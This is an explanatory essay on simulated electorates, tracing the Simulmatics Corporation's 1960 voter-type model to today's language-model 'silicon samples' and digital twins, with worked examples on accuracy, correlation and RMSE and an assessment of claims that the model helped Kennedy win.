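# Simulated Electorates from Simulmatics to Language Models: What Their Record Means for Eliciting Public Values

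## What a simulated population is and what it is asked to do

A simulated population is a set of computer-modelled people that stands in for a real public. An operator puts a question to the model, each modelled person answers, and the operator adds up the answers as if they were survey results. Each member is called a simulated respondent or, in the industry, a "synthetic respondent". Users include marketers who pre-test messages, product teams deciding which features to build first, and policy analysts who want to know how a population might react before they commit resources (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026, *When Synthetic Users Fail*).

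For the 1960 US presidential election, the Simulmatics Corporation sorted the American electorate into 480 voter types, each a group of voters with the same traits that its model treated as one unit. One type was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female." *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) connects that model with current work in which large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, stand in for citizens. Introducing *SimPolitics*, his history of American attempts to solve politics with computers, McKelvey (2026) describes the basic premise of these attempts as predicting how someone will vote, or how a world leader will react to an American move, and says it is common today.

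### From real people to a total

Simulmatics in 1960 and a polling company today follow the same five steps. They collect data on real people, build modelled people from the data, ask the modelled people a question, add up the answers, and act on the total or advise a client to do so.

Gallup's current work with Simile, an AI company founded by Stanford researchers, follows this sequence. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel sat for in-depth interviews starting in autumn 2025. The interviews and ordinary survey answers were used to build software agents. A simulated respondent that draws on one real person's interview or earlier answers, and is meant to answer as that person would, is called a digital twin. Given a new question, the agents use the relevant parts of this record to predict a reply, and the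 replies of a whole "agent bank" approximate those of a random sample. Marlar and Ritter think such banks may help clients anticipate outcomes and make decisions. Gallup keeps the simulated answers out of its published population estimates.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces sentences by repeating that prediction. To make it answer as a particular kind of person, a researcher describes that person in the prompt (the text the model responds to) and adds the question and the permitted answers.

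A silicon sample is a simulated population made by giving a language model demographic descriptions of people and recording its answers in place of theirs. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, made one by prompting a model for each of the 1,500 people in a real poll, and prints a complete example of the prompt. It tells the model to act as a substitute for a human respondent, then gives it the persona of a 61-year-old white woman with a bachelor's degree and an income of $50,000 to $75,000, who lives in Florida, considers herself a moderate and votes "with the Independent party". The model must reply with one of the listed options, word for word. Other researchers skip the personas and ask the model directly what percentage of a population would choose each option.

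However the researcher words the prompt, the model's output is a simulated answer, not an observed opinion. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), calls it "a model-based approximation of what a person might say". That description also fits the voter types of 1960.

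### Predicting, eliciting, authorising

Suppose a city street has room for a bus lane or a row of parking spaces, but not both. The council puts the choice to a simulated population, and 54 per cent prefer the bus lane. The council might want that figure for three different purposes.

Prediction means stating in advance what people will say or do. The council might want to predict how many residents would choose "bus lane" in a poll, or how many would ride the bus once it ran on time. Both questions have right answers, which the council can find later by running the poll or counting the passengers. The questions are separate because many people who endorse a bus lane will go on driving.

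Value elicitation means finding out what people want or hold to be right, so that a decision can follow it. A shopkeeper who ticks "parking" may care only about deliveries before nine in the morning. A lane that starts at nine would then suit her, but the council would learn very little from her tick. She may not have thought of it that way until somebody asked. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that research on aligning AI systems increasingly treats preferences as changeable and partly constructed by the people who hold them, which makes them hard to forecast. Defenders of simulation can answer that a good enough model would predict the considered view as well as the first reaction. It might, but nobody could know without talking the question through with some real residents and comparing their views with the model's predictions.

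Authorisation is permission that residents give by voting, by electing the councillors who decide, or through another procedure they accept as binding. Polls often come close to an election result, but no country counts them in place of ballots. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a scheme in which each citizen would set up and control an agent that could potentially vote on their behalf. Such an agent might have some authority, but that authority would come from the citizen appointing it, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy. High accuracy would be a good reason to appoint the agent, but it could not replace the appointment.

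A silicon sample involves no appointment. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), people are free to decide whether to take part in research, withdraw from it or answer any given question, and the code uses the word "participants" only for human beings. The residents whom the council's model describes make none of these decisions and may never hear of the exercise. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) states that simulated participants "are not people" and presents its results as an argument against substituting them for a public in policy decisions.

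### Accuracy at three levels

Prediction is the task that researchers can score, by comparing the simulation with people's real answers, votes or behaviour (the ground truth). They can do this for the whole population (aggregate accuracy), for parts of it such as young Republicans (subgroup accuracy), or for each person (individual accuracy). Accuracy at one level does not guarantee accuracy at another. The invented figures below are for a city of 1,000 adults.

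| Group | Residents | Real support for the bus lane | Simulated support | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners | 600 | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Residents without a car | 400 | 75% | 90% | +15 |
| Whole city | 1,000 | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The whole-city row weights each group's estimate by the group's share of the real population, a procedure called poststratification. The simulation is 10 points too low for car owners, who are 60 per cent of the city, and 15 points too high for the other 40 per cent, so the two errors cancel exactly. A council would correctly learn from the whole-city row which option had the majority, but the group rows would lead it to think the two sides were much further apart than they are.

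The simulation assigns "bus lane" to 540 residents, and 540 residents do prefer it, but they may not be the same 540. With these group totals, the simulation could match as many as 88 per cent of residents or as few as 44. If it assigned its answers at random within each group, it would be right for about 60 per cent of residents. Assigning "parking" to every car owner and "bus lane" to everyone else would be right for 66 per cent, but would put citywide support for the bus lane at 40 per cent instead of 54.

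Chen and colleagues use a lookup table of this kind as a baseline, because a figure for individual accuracy means little without one. On US social attitudes, the four language models they tested at best matched the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the models scored 11 to 22 points below it, even though they reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

Morris's poll shows errors cancelling in real data. His best model put approval of Donald Trump at 39 per cent, against 42 per cent among the real respondents. Among Black respondents, it put disapproval at 85 per cent when the true figure was 70. It also counted roughly a fifth of Trump's opponents as supporters, but the total partly hides this error because the model counted some supporters as opponents too. Morris wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in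 the outcome, though one would expect cancelling errors to make the total more accurate than the results for subgroups and individuals.

In a survey of people, the figures for men and women must combine into the figure for everyone, since they all come from the same individuals. A language model's answers need not combine this way when it is asked about each group separately. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model's counts of 100 Black men, 102 men who are not Black, and 300 men in total.

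The level that matters depends on the use. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers who publish totals to check them against parallel human estimates, and researchers who release individual answers to show that the answers are accurate for each respondent.

### Correlation and root-mean-square error

Two statistics come up again and again in claims about accuracy. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line when plotted against each other; at 1, the simulated figure rises in perfect step with the real one. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures the size of the misses. Take the difference between each simulated figure *s* and the real figure *t*, square it, average the squares over all *n* items, and take the square root:

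RMSE = √( Σ(*s* − *t*)² / *n* )

The result is in the same units as the figures, here percentage points, and it is zero only when every figure is right.

Suppose the city has five districts of equal size, where actual support for the bus lane is 38, 43, 48, 53 and 58 per cent. A simulation estimates 53, 58, 63, 68 and 73. The correlation is 1 because the simulation puts the districts in the right order and at the right distances from one another. The RMSE is 15 points because every estimate is 15 points too high. The bus lane actually loses, with 48 per cent support across the city, but the simulation shows it winning in every district.

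Correlation is unaffected by an error that shifts every figure by the same amount or stretches them all by the same factor, because its formula subtracts each set's own average and divides by its spread before comparing the two sets. A simulation that got the city average right but doubled each district's distance from it would also have a correlation of 1, with an RMSE of about 7 points.

Morris reports a correlation of 0.93 between simulated and real opinion across population groups, and an average error of 8 points for the race and age groups he examined. He also cites Yu and colleagues (2024), who obtained a correlation above 0.9 with state results in the 2020 presidential race. Because that race was long over, this was not an out-of-sample test, which checks a model against answers or events it could not have seen when it was built.

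RMSE is easier to judge beside the error of an ordinary poll. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates a language model by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. When opinion splits 60 to 40, a random sample of 100 people has an RMSE of about 4.9 points, and a sample of 400 has half that. (By the same calculation, the 15-point miss in the five districts is about what one would get from polling eleven people in each.) Sixteen models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, matched random samples of 6 to 23 people on older survey questions and 7 to 49 on polls conducted after the models' training. These figures are averages in which large misses count heavily, because the errors are squared. The best model was more accurate than a sample of 23 on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of its questions produced half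 of its squared error.

### Old failures and new citizens

Language-model citizens may or may not repeat the failures of earlier ventures. The new models can take a question in any wording, on almost any subject, which a table of voter types could not, but the people who sell and buy simulations may still face the same temptations as in 1960. McKelvey wants readers to respond to each new claim by asking "what AI?" and how it differs from the last so-called AI. His own doubts began when he found a 1972 library book, *Computers and Political Campaigning*, and realised that predictions of a computer revolution in campaigning were at least 40 years old.

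Six kinds of failure are worth watching for.

- Overclaiming: the seller or researcher promises more than the tests support, for instance by offering a good citywide total as proof that the model knows each neighbourhood.
- Thin or old data. A model can only be as good as the record of the people it imitates. Bang and colleagues find that even the best model is worth just 13 to 17 respondents on surveys of populations with a small presence online, and Gallup plans to measure how fast its agents go stale as the world changes.
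- No test at the point of use. Rothschild and colleagues caution against assuming that good performance on one task, or in one year, will carry over to the next. Morris's best model came within a few points on Trump's approval. On a proposal to limit local zoning rules it found 59 per cent in favour, where the real figure was 28 per cent, and it gave no "don't know" answers at all, although 29 per cent of the real respondents had chosen that option.
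- Secrecy, about the method or about the fact of simulation. AAPOR now requires researchers to identify AI-generated cases and says that "poll" and "survey" should not describe them. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported what "a majority of people" think of their doctors, and *AI polls are fake polls* points out that the people were language models run by a company named Aaru. Axios later updated the story to say that Aaru is an AI simulation firm, as Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts.
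- Use for manipulation. A model that predicts how a group will react to a message can also help to pick the message that moves the group. Simulmatics proposed to "predict and manipulate the future", in the words of Penguin Random House's summary of *If Then*, Jill Lepore's history of the company. A proposal of that sort is evidence of intent, and whether anybody's vote changed is a separate matter that needs its own evidence.
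- Displacement of real participation. Simulated answers are fast, cheap and repeatable, and eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* sees a risk that they will crowd out public engagement instead of adding to it. A council that runs a simulation in place of a public meeting also loses the occasion on which residents could have told it that the simulation was wrong.

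## The Simulmatics model of the 1960 election

Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising executive and lifelong Democrat, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959. On election night in 1952, he had watched a CBS computer forecast Dwight Eisenhower's victory over Adlai Stevenson. This convinced him that Democrats could use such a machine, according to The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, a review of Lepore's history of the company. He gathered a team of behavioural scientists to build one, including Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, and William McPhee, a sociologist who designed part of the program.

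Voting was a sensible place to start. In Data & Society's *We Don't Want the Program* (2020), an interview about her book, Lepore explains that few other kinds of behaviour in the 1950s had left so much data, in censuses, polls and election returns. Greenfield's company expected that a model that could predict votes would later predict purchases. Its first client was the Democratic National Committee and its second was John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign.

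Greenfield also hoped the simulation would support a particular conclusion. According to Lepore, he wanted to simulate the 1960 election with Black voters properly counted, then show the result to the Democratic nominee as a reason to take a stronger stand on civil rights. The company's first study was about Black voters, many of whom had gone over to Eisenhower. The study may well have been right, but the people advising its readers had wanted to give that advice before they had a computer program.

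### A hundred thousand old interviews

Pool and Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, described the method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), an article for *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The company built the 1960 model from existing polls and did no interviews of its own. It took about fifty surveys from the election seasons of 1952 to 1958, with some 85,000 respondents, from the Roper Center, a polling archive in Williamstown, Massachusetts. It later added about fifteen surveys on the 1960 race. Accounts of the total differ. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* gives "over 100,000 voters", while Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018), a blog post on the company and the novel it inspired, gives 130,000 interviews.

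The oldest of these interviews were eight years old when Kennedy ran, and some of the people interviewed had since died. The company accepted old interviews because it needed so many. A national poll of the time might have 1,000 respondents, or about two for each of the 480 voter types, which is too few to be useful. With 100,000 respondents, each type would have about 208 on average, enough to estimate an evenly split opinion with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

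The average overstates how much data the model had, though, because types differed greatly in size and no single survey asked about everything. Pool and his colleagues sorted the questions into 52 issue clusters, each combining differently worded questions on one subject, such as foreign aid or civil rights. Some clusters held other political facts about a type, including how its members meant to vote. This produced a table of 480 rows and 52 columns, or nearly 25,000 cells. Each cell recorded how many people of that type had answered questions in that cluster, and what percentages were for, against or undecided. Some cells must have been based on very few people.

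Pooling answers from different years also assumes that any change in opinion was similar across voter types. If support for foreign aid fell between 1952 and 1958, an average of the two years describes neither, but it can still show how the types compare if support fell by about the same amount in each. The whole table depended on this pooling. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review of the project in a European sociology journal, gives modest support for it in a note, reporting that levels of response did vary over time but that tests "gave some suggestion of linearity across voter-types".

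More interviews could not make up for the people and questions the pollsters had left out. The model used surveys by George Gallup and Elmo Roper. Lepore says Gallup did not poll Black voters and would not ask white people about civil rights, because Southern newspapers that carried his column did not want to print the answers. If she is right, the archive was weakest on civil rights, the subject Greenfield cared about most.

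The designers decided in advance to define the types by region, size of town, sex, race, income, party and religion. *Election Simulation* mentions an alternative that other researchers had just proposed, tree analysis, which searches the survey data for the divisions that best separate people's answers. Eugene Burdick, a political scientist who had once worked for Greenfield, printed the complete list of 480 types as an appendix to his 1964 novel *The 480*, according to a review of Lepore's book quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2020).

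### Building a state out of types

American presidential elections turn on states, and a national poll of 1,000 people may contain two or three from Vermont. The company got round this by assembling each state from its mix of types. If *w* is the share of a state's voters who belong to a type, and *v* is the share of that type who favour Kennedy, then

Kennedy's vote in the state = Σ (*w* × *v*), added up over all the types in the state.

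This is poststratification, and later statistical models of state opinion use the same step with more current polls. The 1960 version treated a "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female" voter as the same in Ohio and Nebraska. Its estimates for the two states could differ only because their proportions of each voter type differed. It did not account for local factors such as a popular governor, a strike or a strong party organisation.

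### The religion simulation

Kennedy was a Catholic, and no Catholic had ever won the presidency. Al Smith, the only previous Catholic nominee of a major party, had lost heavily in 1928. Robert Kennedy, who managed his brother's campaign, asked Simulmatics whether to play the issue down or to confront it and condemn anti-Catholic prejudice.

A table of past opinions could not answer that directly, so the modellers added a theory. It came from earlier election studies at Columbia University, including *Voting* (1954), which McPhee had written with Bernard Berelson and Paul Lazarsfeld. Some voters are under cross-pressure, meaning that two of their loyalties pull them towards different candidates. Such people are more likely than others to change sides, and also more likely to stay at home. In 1960 party and religion could pull together or apart:

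- Protestant Republicans had no reason to waver. The model had them vote as they had in 1956.
- Protestant Democrats were under cross-pressure. Some would desert Kennedy for Richard Nixon and others would not vote.
- Catholic Republicans felt the opposite pull, and some would cross over to Kennedy.
- Catholic Democrats had two reasons to support him, so those who had strayed to Eisenhower could be expected back.

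The example below, including its switching rates, is invented to show how the rule produces a state result. It has two states with only three types of voter, and it leaves out non-voting for now.

| Voter type | Democratic vote in 1956 | Effect of religion | Vote for Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Republicans | 10% | None | 10% |
| Protestant Democrats | 80% | One in eight Democratic voters defects | 70% |
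| Catholic Republicans | 10% | One in three Republican voters crosses over | 40% |

In the first state, 30 per cent of voters are Protestant Republicans, 60 per cent are Protestant Democrats and 10 per cent are Catholic Republicans. On the 1956 pattern, the Democrats would get 3 + 48 + 1 = 52 per cent. With the religion rule, Kennedy gets 3 + 42 + 4 = 49 per cent and loses. In the second state, the same groups make up 10, 50 and 40 per cent of voters. The religion rule raises the Democratic vote from 1 + 40 + 4 = 45 per cent to 1 + 35 + 16 = 52 per cent, and Kennedy wins a state that Stevenson would have lost.

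We can now add non-voting back in. If one Protestant Democrat in six stays home in the first state, 90 of every 100 people vote, and 42 of those 90 choose Kennedy. His share drops from 49 per cent to under 47.

The result depends heavily on the switching rates. If one Catholic Republican voter in four crosses over in the second state, instead of one in three, Kennedy gets 49 per cent and loses it. The real model also depended on such rates. Old polls could show how each type had voted in 1956 and whether its members said they would accept a Catholic president, but not how people voted with a Catholic on the ballot, because there had not been one for 32 years. The modellers had to use their own judgement for that part, and the computer could only work out the consequences.

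According to Chicago Boyz, the simulation predicted that open conflict over religion would lose Kennedy eleven states with 122 electoral votes and win him six with 132. The report to the campaign argued that he had already lost most of the Protestants he was going to lose. "The net worst has been done," it said, in a passage reproduced in The Saturday Evening Post. It predicted that if the quarrel turned bitter, Catholics and others who resented prejudice would rally to him. The issue was already losing him votes without winning him any, so the report concluded that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug".

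This reasoning is good because the choice to speak out depends on how many more votes it would lose, however many Kennedy's Catholicism would lose in total. Polls could show whether Protestants had already defected, but the expected rally against bigotry was a forecast about a campaign that had not happened yet. The electoral arithmetic also left little room for error, since a gain of 132 votes against a loss of 122 was a net gain of only 10. New Jersey alone had 16 votes, according to *Most States Are Close, but Democrats Are Out Front*, Time's state-by-state forecast that autumn. A mistake about one state of that size among the six gains would have turned the net gain into a net loss.

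### How close the state results came

After the election, Pool and Abelson compared the simulated state results with the actual ones. The correlation usually quoted is about 0.82, across 32 Northern states. The company had run its religion simulation in August, before anyone had voted, so the comparison is a proper out-of-sample test, which many later claims for simulated populations lack.

A correlation of 0.82 means that the simulated figures account for about two-thirds of the variation among the states (0.82 squared is 0.67). Together with the official returns, it also gives a minimum size for the errors, though not their actual size. Outside the South and the border states, Kennedy's share of the vote had a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. Even if someone had shifted and stretched the simulated figures afterwards to fit the real ones as closely as possible, the root-mean-square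 error would still have been 5.3 × √(1 − 0.82²), or about 3 points. The uncorrected error must have been at least that large. Kennedy finished within 3 points of half the vote in more than a dozen of these states, including New York, California and Illinois. The model was therefore much less able to predict the winner in the close states that decided the election than to distinguish Rhode Island from Nebraska.

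One likely source of error is the model's rules. *Election Simulation* points out that the equation for Protestant Republicans started from 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide, and so had "an attraction for Nixon" built into it. Nixon was less popular than Eisenhower, so a rule that gives him Eisenhower's votes will tend to set Kennedy's figure too low in every state. The correlation would hardly show this error.

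The reviewer recalculated several of the project's figures from its published tables and considered whether to give large states more weight, since an error in New York matters more than one in Vermont. Weighting each state by its electoral vote made no substantial difference to the correlation or the root-mean-square error, as Pool confirmed in a February 1965 letter to the reviewer.

Simply carrying over earlier votes would not have done as well as the model, according to the official returns. Across the states outside the South and the border region, the correlation between Stevenson's share in 1956 and Kennedy's in 1960 is about 0.4. Using Stevenson's figures unchanged would have missed by about 10 points, mostly because Kennedy did much better everywhere. Adding the average gain of 8 or 9 points to every state would have cut the error to about 5 points, which is hardly better than giving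 every state the same figure.

So the model's religion rule added information that the 1956 results lacked, because it predicted the pattern of Kennedy's gains over Stevenson. Kennedy's share was 22 points above Stevenson's in Rhode Island, 20 in Massachusetts and 17 in Connecticut, all heavily Catholic, but less than 3 points higher in Iowa and almost unchanged in South Dakota.

A fairer comparison for the simulation would therefore be the 1956 vote adjusted for the proportion of Catholics in each state, which one person could calculate in an afternoon with an almanac. Time's forecast took religion into account without a computer in New Jersey, which it noted was 43 per cent Catholic, and in Montana, which was 23 per cent. The 0.82 correlation is good evidence that religion would reshape the vote, but weak evidence that predicting this required 480 voter types and 52 issue clusters.

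### The missing South and the 1964 rerun

All these figures leave out the South. The eleven states of the old Confederacy gave Kennedy 81 of his 303 electoral votes, so more than a quarter of his total came from states that the published correlation does not cover. The region was hard to simulate with a model of this kind. Officials kept most Black citizens from voting, so a Southern state's population was a poor guide to its electorate. Party loyalty also meant something different there, because many white Southerners called themselves Democrats but disagreed with the national party on civil rights. The South also had many Protestant Democrats, the group that the religion rule affected most.

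A model can also look accurate on a single election because it happens to include the right issue. Pool and Abelson, joined by the political scientist Samuel Popkin, described the project in a 1964 book, and the revised edition, Pool, Popkin and Abelson's *Candidates, issues and strategies* (1965), extended it to the 1964 election. Lyndon Johnson's campaign had turned the company down, as Library Journal's review of *If Then* mentions, so there has been no dispute over whether the 1964 simulation won him the election.

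The 1964 election severely tested the old interviews. Neither Johnson nor his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, was a Catholic, so the modellers could not use the rule about a Catholic candidate that they had relied on most in 1960. Civil rights had also changed how states voted. Georgia, where Kennedy had taken more than 60 per cent of the vote, went to Goldwater, and Vermont voted for a Democrat for president for the first time. The modellers could keep their voter types, but they needed new rules about which issues would sway those voters.

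Because the model needs new rules for each election, a successful rerun partly reflects its designers' judgment in choosing the decisive issue. Repeated successes would be stronger evidence for a model that applied one fixed rule throughout. In 1960 Pool and his colleagues made a good choice in advance, but it was not a difficult one because newspapers were widely discussing Kennedy's religion.

### Did it help Kennedy win?

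The claim that it did drew public notice, and then alarm, after Harper's Magazine published an article by Thomas Morgan in December 1960. *Before Google and Facebook*, Mnookin's review of Lepore's book, describes Morgan's story as being that a top-secret computer called the "People Machine" had "orchestrated" the victory. Morgan was not a disinterested witness, since he was a friend of Greenfield's and had edited reports for Simulmatics, according to The New Republic.

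Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, replied, "We did not use the machine." According to Chicago Boyz, *The Victory Lab*, a later book on campaign science, calls that a lie. Salinger's statement may have been narrowly true, since it was Simulmatics that used the computer, an IBM 704. But the campaign had asked for the work, and Robert Kennedy received the report on religion.

It is harder to tell whether the report changed anything, and the argument that it did rests mainly on timing. On 12 September 1960, less than three weeks after Robert Kennedy got the report, his brother John spoke about his faith to Protestant ministers in Houston. The speech became famous, and it broadly followed the company's advice.

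But Kennedy had already chosen this course. He had talked about his religion to the country's newspaper editors in April and had campaigned on it in the West Virginia primary in May. On 10 August the evangelist Billy Graham wrote to commend him for facing the issue "squarely and courageously" (Graham 1960, *Letter From Billy Graham to John F. Kennedy*). The Simulmatics report reached the campaign about two weeks later. Kennedy also had a more immediate reason to speak in Houston. Early in September about 150 Protestant clergy, including the best-selling author Norman Vincent Peale, had met to warn against a Catholic president. Their meeting backfired, and Kennedy used the speech to take advantage of that.

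The speech did not follow the advice closely, either. Simulmatics expected Kennedy to gain from the anger of people who resented bigotry, but in Houston he spent much of his time reassuring Protestants that his church would not direct his decisions. He had already annoyed at least one fellow Catholic with an earlier assurance that no religious tenet could override his oath of office. *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Presidential Campaigns* (Newman, 1987) describes a March 1959 letter in the campaign's files whose writer thought Kennedy had only a superficial knowledge of his own religion.

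The same files show how much other advice Kennedy had. His staff commissioned polls from Louis Harris from 1957 to 1960, and Theodore White's chronicle of the campaign places Harris in its "inner circle". An office under James Wine, whom the campaign had hired from the National Council of Churches, answered up to a thousand letters a week about Kennedy's religion. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen had been working on the Catholic vote since 1956, when he wrote a memorandum that the campaign passed off as the work of a Connecticut party leader. In it he estimated that "normally Democratic Catholics" had made up about 7 per cent of Eisenhower's total vote in 1952. According to the passage printed by Time, they would be worth 132 electoral votes if Stevenson could win them back. Four years later, perhaps by coincidence, the simulation gave the same number for the six states Kennedy stood to gain.

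The claim that Simulmatics influenced the campaign through its study of Black voters has a similar weakness. Simulmatics urged a stronger position on civil rights, and Kennedy did regain many Black voters who had left the party under Eisenhower. But Newman's guide gives much of the credit to events in October, which no simulation had covered. After Martin Luther King Jr. was arrested at a sit-in in Atlanta and sentenced to four months' hard labour, Kennedy telephoned Coretta Scott King, and his brother called the judge.

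Lepore judges that many of the recommendations repeated "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among Kennedy's advisers. The Computer History Museum, introducing a conversation with her, says that newspapers overstated the effect on the election. The report may still have been useful to the Kennedys, since politicians often pay for analysis that agrees with them to help settle an argument among the staff or steady a nervous candidate. But there is no sign that it won over voters who would otherwise have chosen Nixon.

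The closeness of the result made the larger claim hard to refute. Kennedy won the popular vote by about 113,000 out of nearly 69 million, roughly one vote in 600. With a margin that small, almost anyone who had helped him could say he would have lost without them, and Greenfield had a commercial motive to say so.

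## Simulmatics after 1960: publicity, failed contracts and collapse

Morgan's article in *Harper's* made the "People Machine" famous, but it was more cautious about the simulation's influence on the election than its reputation suggests. In a passage reprinted in Digital Trends' *The birth of big data*, he wrote that on the religious issue the simulation might at most have lent "some psychological support" to Kennedy strategists who already agreed with it. He also asked whether Americans could keep "our traditions of privacy" while the machines needed more and more data.

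Readers were alarmed anyway. The Computer History Museum describes near-universal condemnation of a tool that seemed to give one side an unfair advantage and to categorise people like things. The outcry was brief, and Greenfield, who believed that no publicity was bad, benefited from it. According to The New Republic, within a few months he had a new set of corporate clients and had hired Morgan to run the company's public relations. Harper's returned to the People Machine in September 1961 with an editor's column that its archive files under "conflict of interests" and "objectivity".

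Simulmatics was now famous, and Greenfield presented its one working model as something far more general. He told investors that the company's main business would be "estimating probable human behavior by the use of computer technology" (quoted in Slashdot's *Long Before Cambridge Analytica, Simulmatics Linked Data and Politics*). His staff told clients that the method was like weather forecasting, which works best when the forecaster has past patterns as well as current readings. But weather forecasters have years of daily records and learn the next day whether they were right, while Simulmatics had something similar for American elections and very little else.

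### Burdick's objection and the founders' answer

Burdick turned down an offer to work for Simulmatics and wrote *The 480* instead. In the novel, he warns of a "new underworld" of highly educated people with slide rules and computers. He had met none of them who had "malignant political designs on the American public", but he feared that they might "radically reconstruct the American political system" without noticing.

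Lepore explains the reasoning behind this in her interview with Data & Society. In an election, each citizen is supposed to judge which candidate would serve everyone best, which requires hearing what the candidates offer everyone. If a campaign divides voters into types and fits a message to each, a middle-aged Catholic woman in New England hears the message prepared for her type, and the campaign is in effect inviting her to vote as a member of that group. She cannot weigh the candidate's plans for the whole country if nobody has told her about them. In Lepore's account, Burdick therefore objected to the sorting of voters as well as to the simulation.

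This argument holds even if the model is accurate, since a more accurate model would make matters worse by letting the campaign fit its messages more closely. A sceptic could answer that politicians had always courted voters by group, as Sorensen's memorandum on Catholics shows, although no party boss ever worked with 480 groups at once. The company's best-known advice to Kennedy was also to say one thing in public, where Protestants and Catholics would both hear it. The Saturday Evening Post recounts that Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, later contrasted a campaign that speaks in the public square with one that whispers in each voter's ear. By that test, Kennedy was still campaigning publicly in 1960, and Burdick was describing where sorting voters could lead in the future.

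The founders could reply that sorting voters helped a party hear people the pollsters had left out. If Black voters are missing from the polls, or too few to affect the average, a candidate who reads only the average won't learn what they want. Lepore calls the company's scientists idealists and says they would have been shocked if anyone had called their work hostile to civil rights.

Their reply answers part of the objection, because a candidate who learns what a neglected group wants and then takes a public stand on it gives every voter something to judge. But the same table would have been equally useful to a candidate who wanted to promise civil rights to Black voters in Chicago and keep quiet about the issue in Atlanta.

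Lepore also doubts that anyone needed a model to find out what Black Americans wanted. In 1960, while the company was writing a FORTRAN program to understand Black voters, students were sitting in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and anyone could watch them on television. There was a case for the program as a tool for prediction, because a candidate could not learn from a sit-in how many votes a stronger civil rights plank would win him in Illinois. But a simulation could not improve on the answer the protesters had already given about what they held to be right.

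She points out that the company mostly tried to predict the behaviour of Black voters, housewives and Vietnamese peasants, groups that none of the men who ran it belonged to.

### Soap, cereal and election night

Greenfield told advertisers that his company could sort shoppers into types, as it had sorted voters, to work out how to sell them a brand of soap or breakfast cereal. Colgate-Palmolive and Ralston Purina bought advice on advertising, and television stations bought advice on media.

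Simulmatics had difficulty getting data for this work because information about consumer purchases was mostly in private hands. The big Madison Avenue agencies had large data sets of their own, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *If Then*, and Simulmatics needed them to share. Agencies such as BBDO chose to keep their data and build their own models. Their choice is understandable, since the data was scarce and Pool and Abelson had already described the method in an academic journal.

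It is unclear what the advertisers got for their money. Digital Trends calls it "murky" whether clients used the company's reports at all. In 1964, Burdick's novel presented the company's methods as a threat to the republic. That same year, the writer Irving Kristol dismissed Simulmatics as "a struggling little company" that had trouble making ends meet. (Roughly) Daily quotes his remark and says he wasn't wrong.

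The New York Times wanted Simulmatics to do a different job for the 1962 midterm elections, analyzing the returns by computer as they came in on election night. (Digital Trends places the contract in 1964.) This time there was plenty of data. An analyst can compare a district's first counts with its past results and project the change onto similar districts that have yet to report. This didn't require simulated voters, so the job had less to do with the People Machine than the company's name suggested.

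Lepore describes it as a big project. According to Digital Trends, the trials before the election were "buggy" and the newspaper cancelled the contract. A newspaper could compare the company's work with the official count within a day or so, a quick check that advertisers didn't have. The newspaper was the customer best able to test the product, which may help explain why it cancelled.

### Camelot and the road to Saigon

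The company's next large customer was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, which asked for a proposal on "dealing with the problems of counter-insurgency". Relations between the military and the universities were poor at the time.

Project Camelot was a US Army programme meant to predict uprisings in foreign countries and help governments prevent them. It was not a Simulmatics contract, but according to The New Republic, studies by Pool and a few others at the company had provided an early blueprint for it. *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007) describes the academics who worked with the military as apparently "on the verge of accomplishing their goal" in early 1965. That summer, news of the project caused an outcry in Chile, and the Pentagon cancelled it. Many critics objected that an army with an interest in stopping revolutions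 was paying scholars to study them in other countries, but did not dispute the quality of the research.

The quarrel spread well beyond Camelot. ARPA had also paid for independent studies of the peoples of the Himalayas, with no immediate military purpose. One of the scholars learned only later that his university's money came from the Defense Department, and he refused it. The Indian government disowned the programme. Deitchman (1976), an ARPA official who managed such research, writes in his memoir *The Best-Laid Schemes* that the agency decided in mid-1968 to stop funding it at universities.

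Simulmatics offered a way round the problem because professors could join the company as individuals to study a particular question, without their universities having to sign anything. Deitchman saw this as a promising model for keeping academic expertise available to the military. The Computer History Museum is more critical, describing the company as in many ways a shell that hid the professors' part in military research from public scrutiny. By both accounts, ARPA was buying access to well-connected scholars more than a simulation.

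### Asking villagers in Vietnam

Simulmatics opened an office in Saigon in 1965, and Deitchman dates its substantial contract, for several research tasks, to 1967. The company set out to assess how well the American effort to win Vietnamese "hearts and minds" was working, partly by drawing up psychological profiles of the population. It had made its name in 1960 by predicting answers from an archive of old polls, without interviewing anyone. It had no such archive for Vietnam, so it had to conduct interviews.

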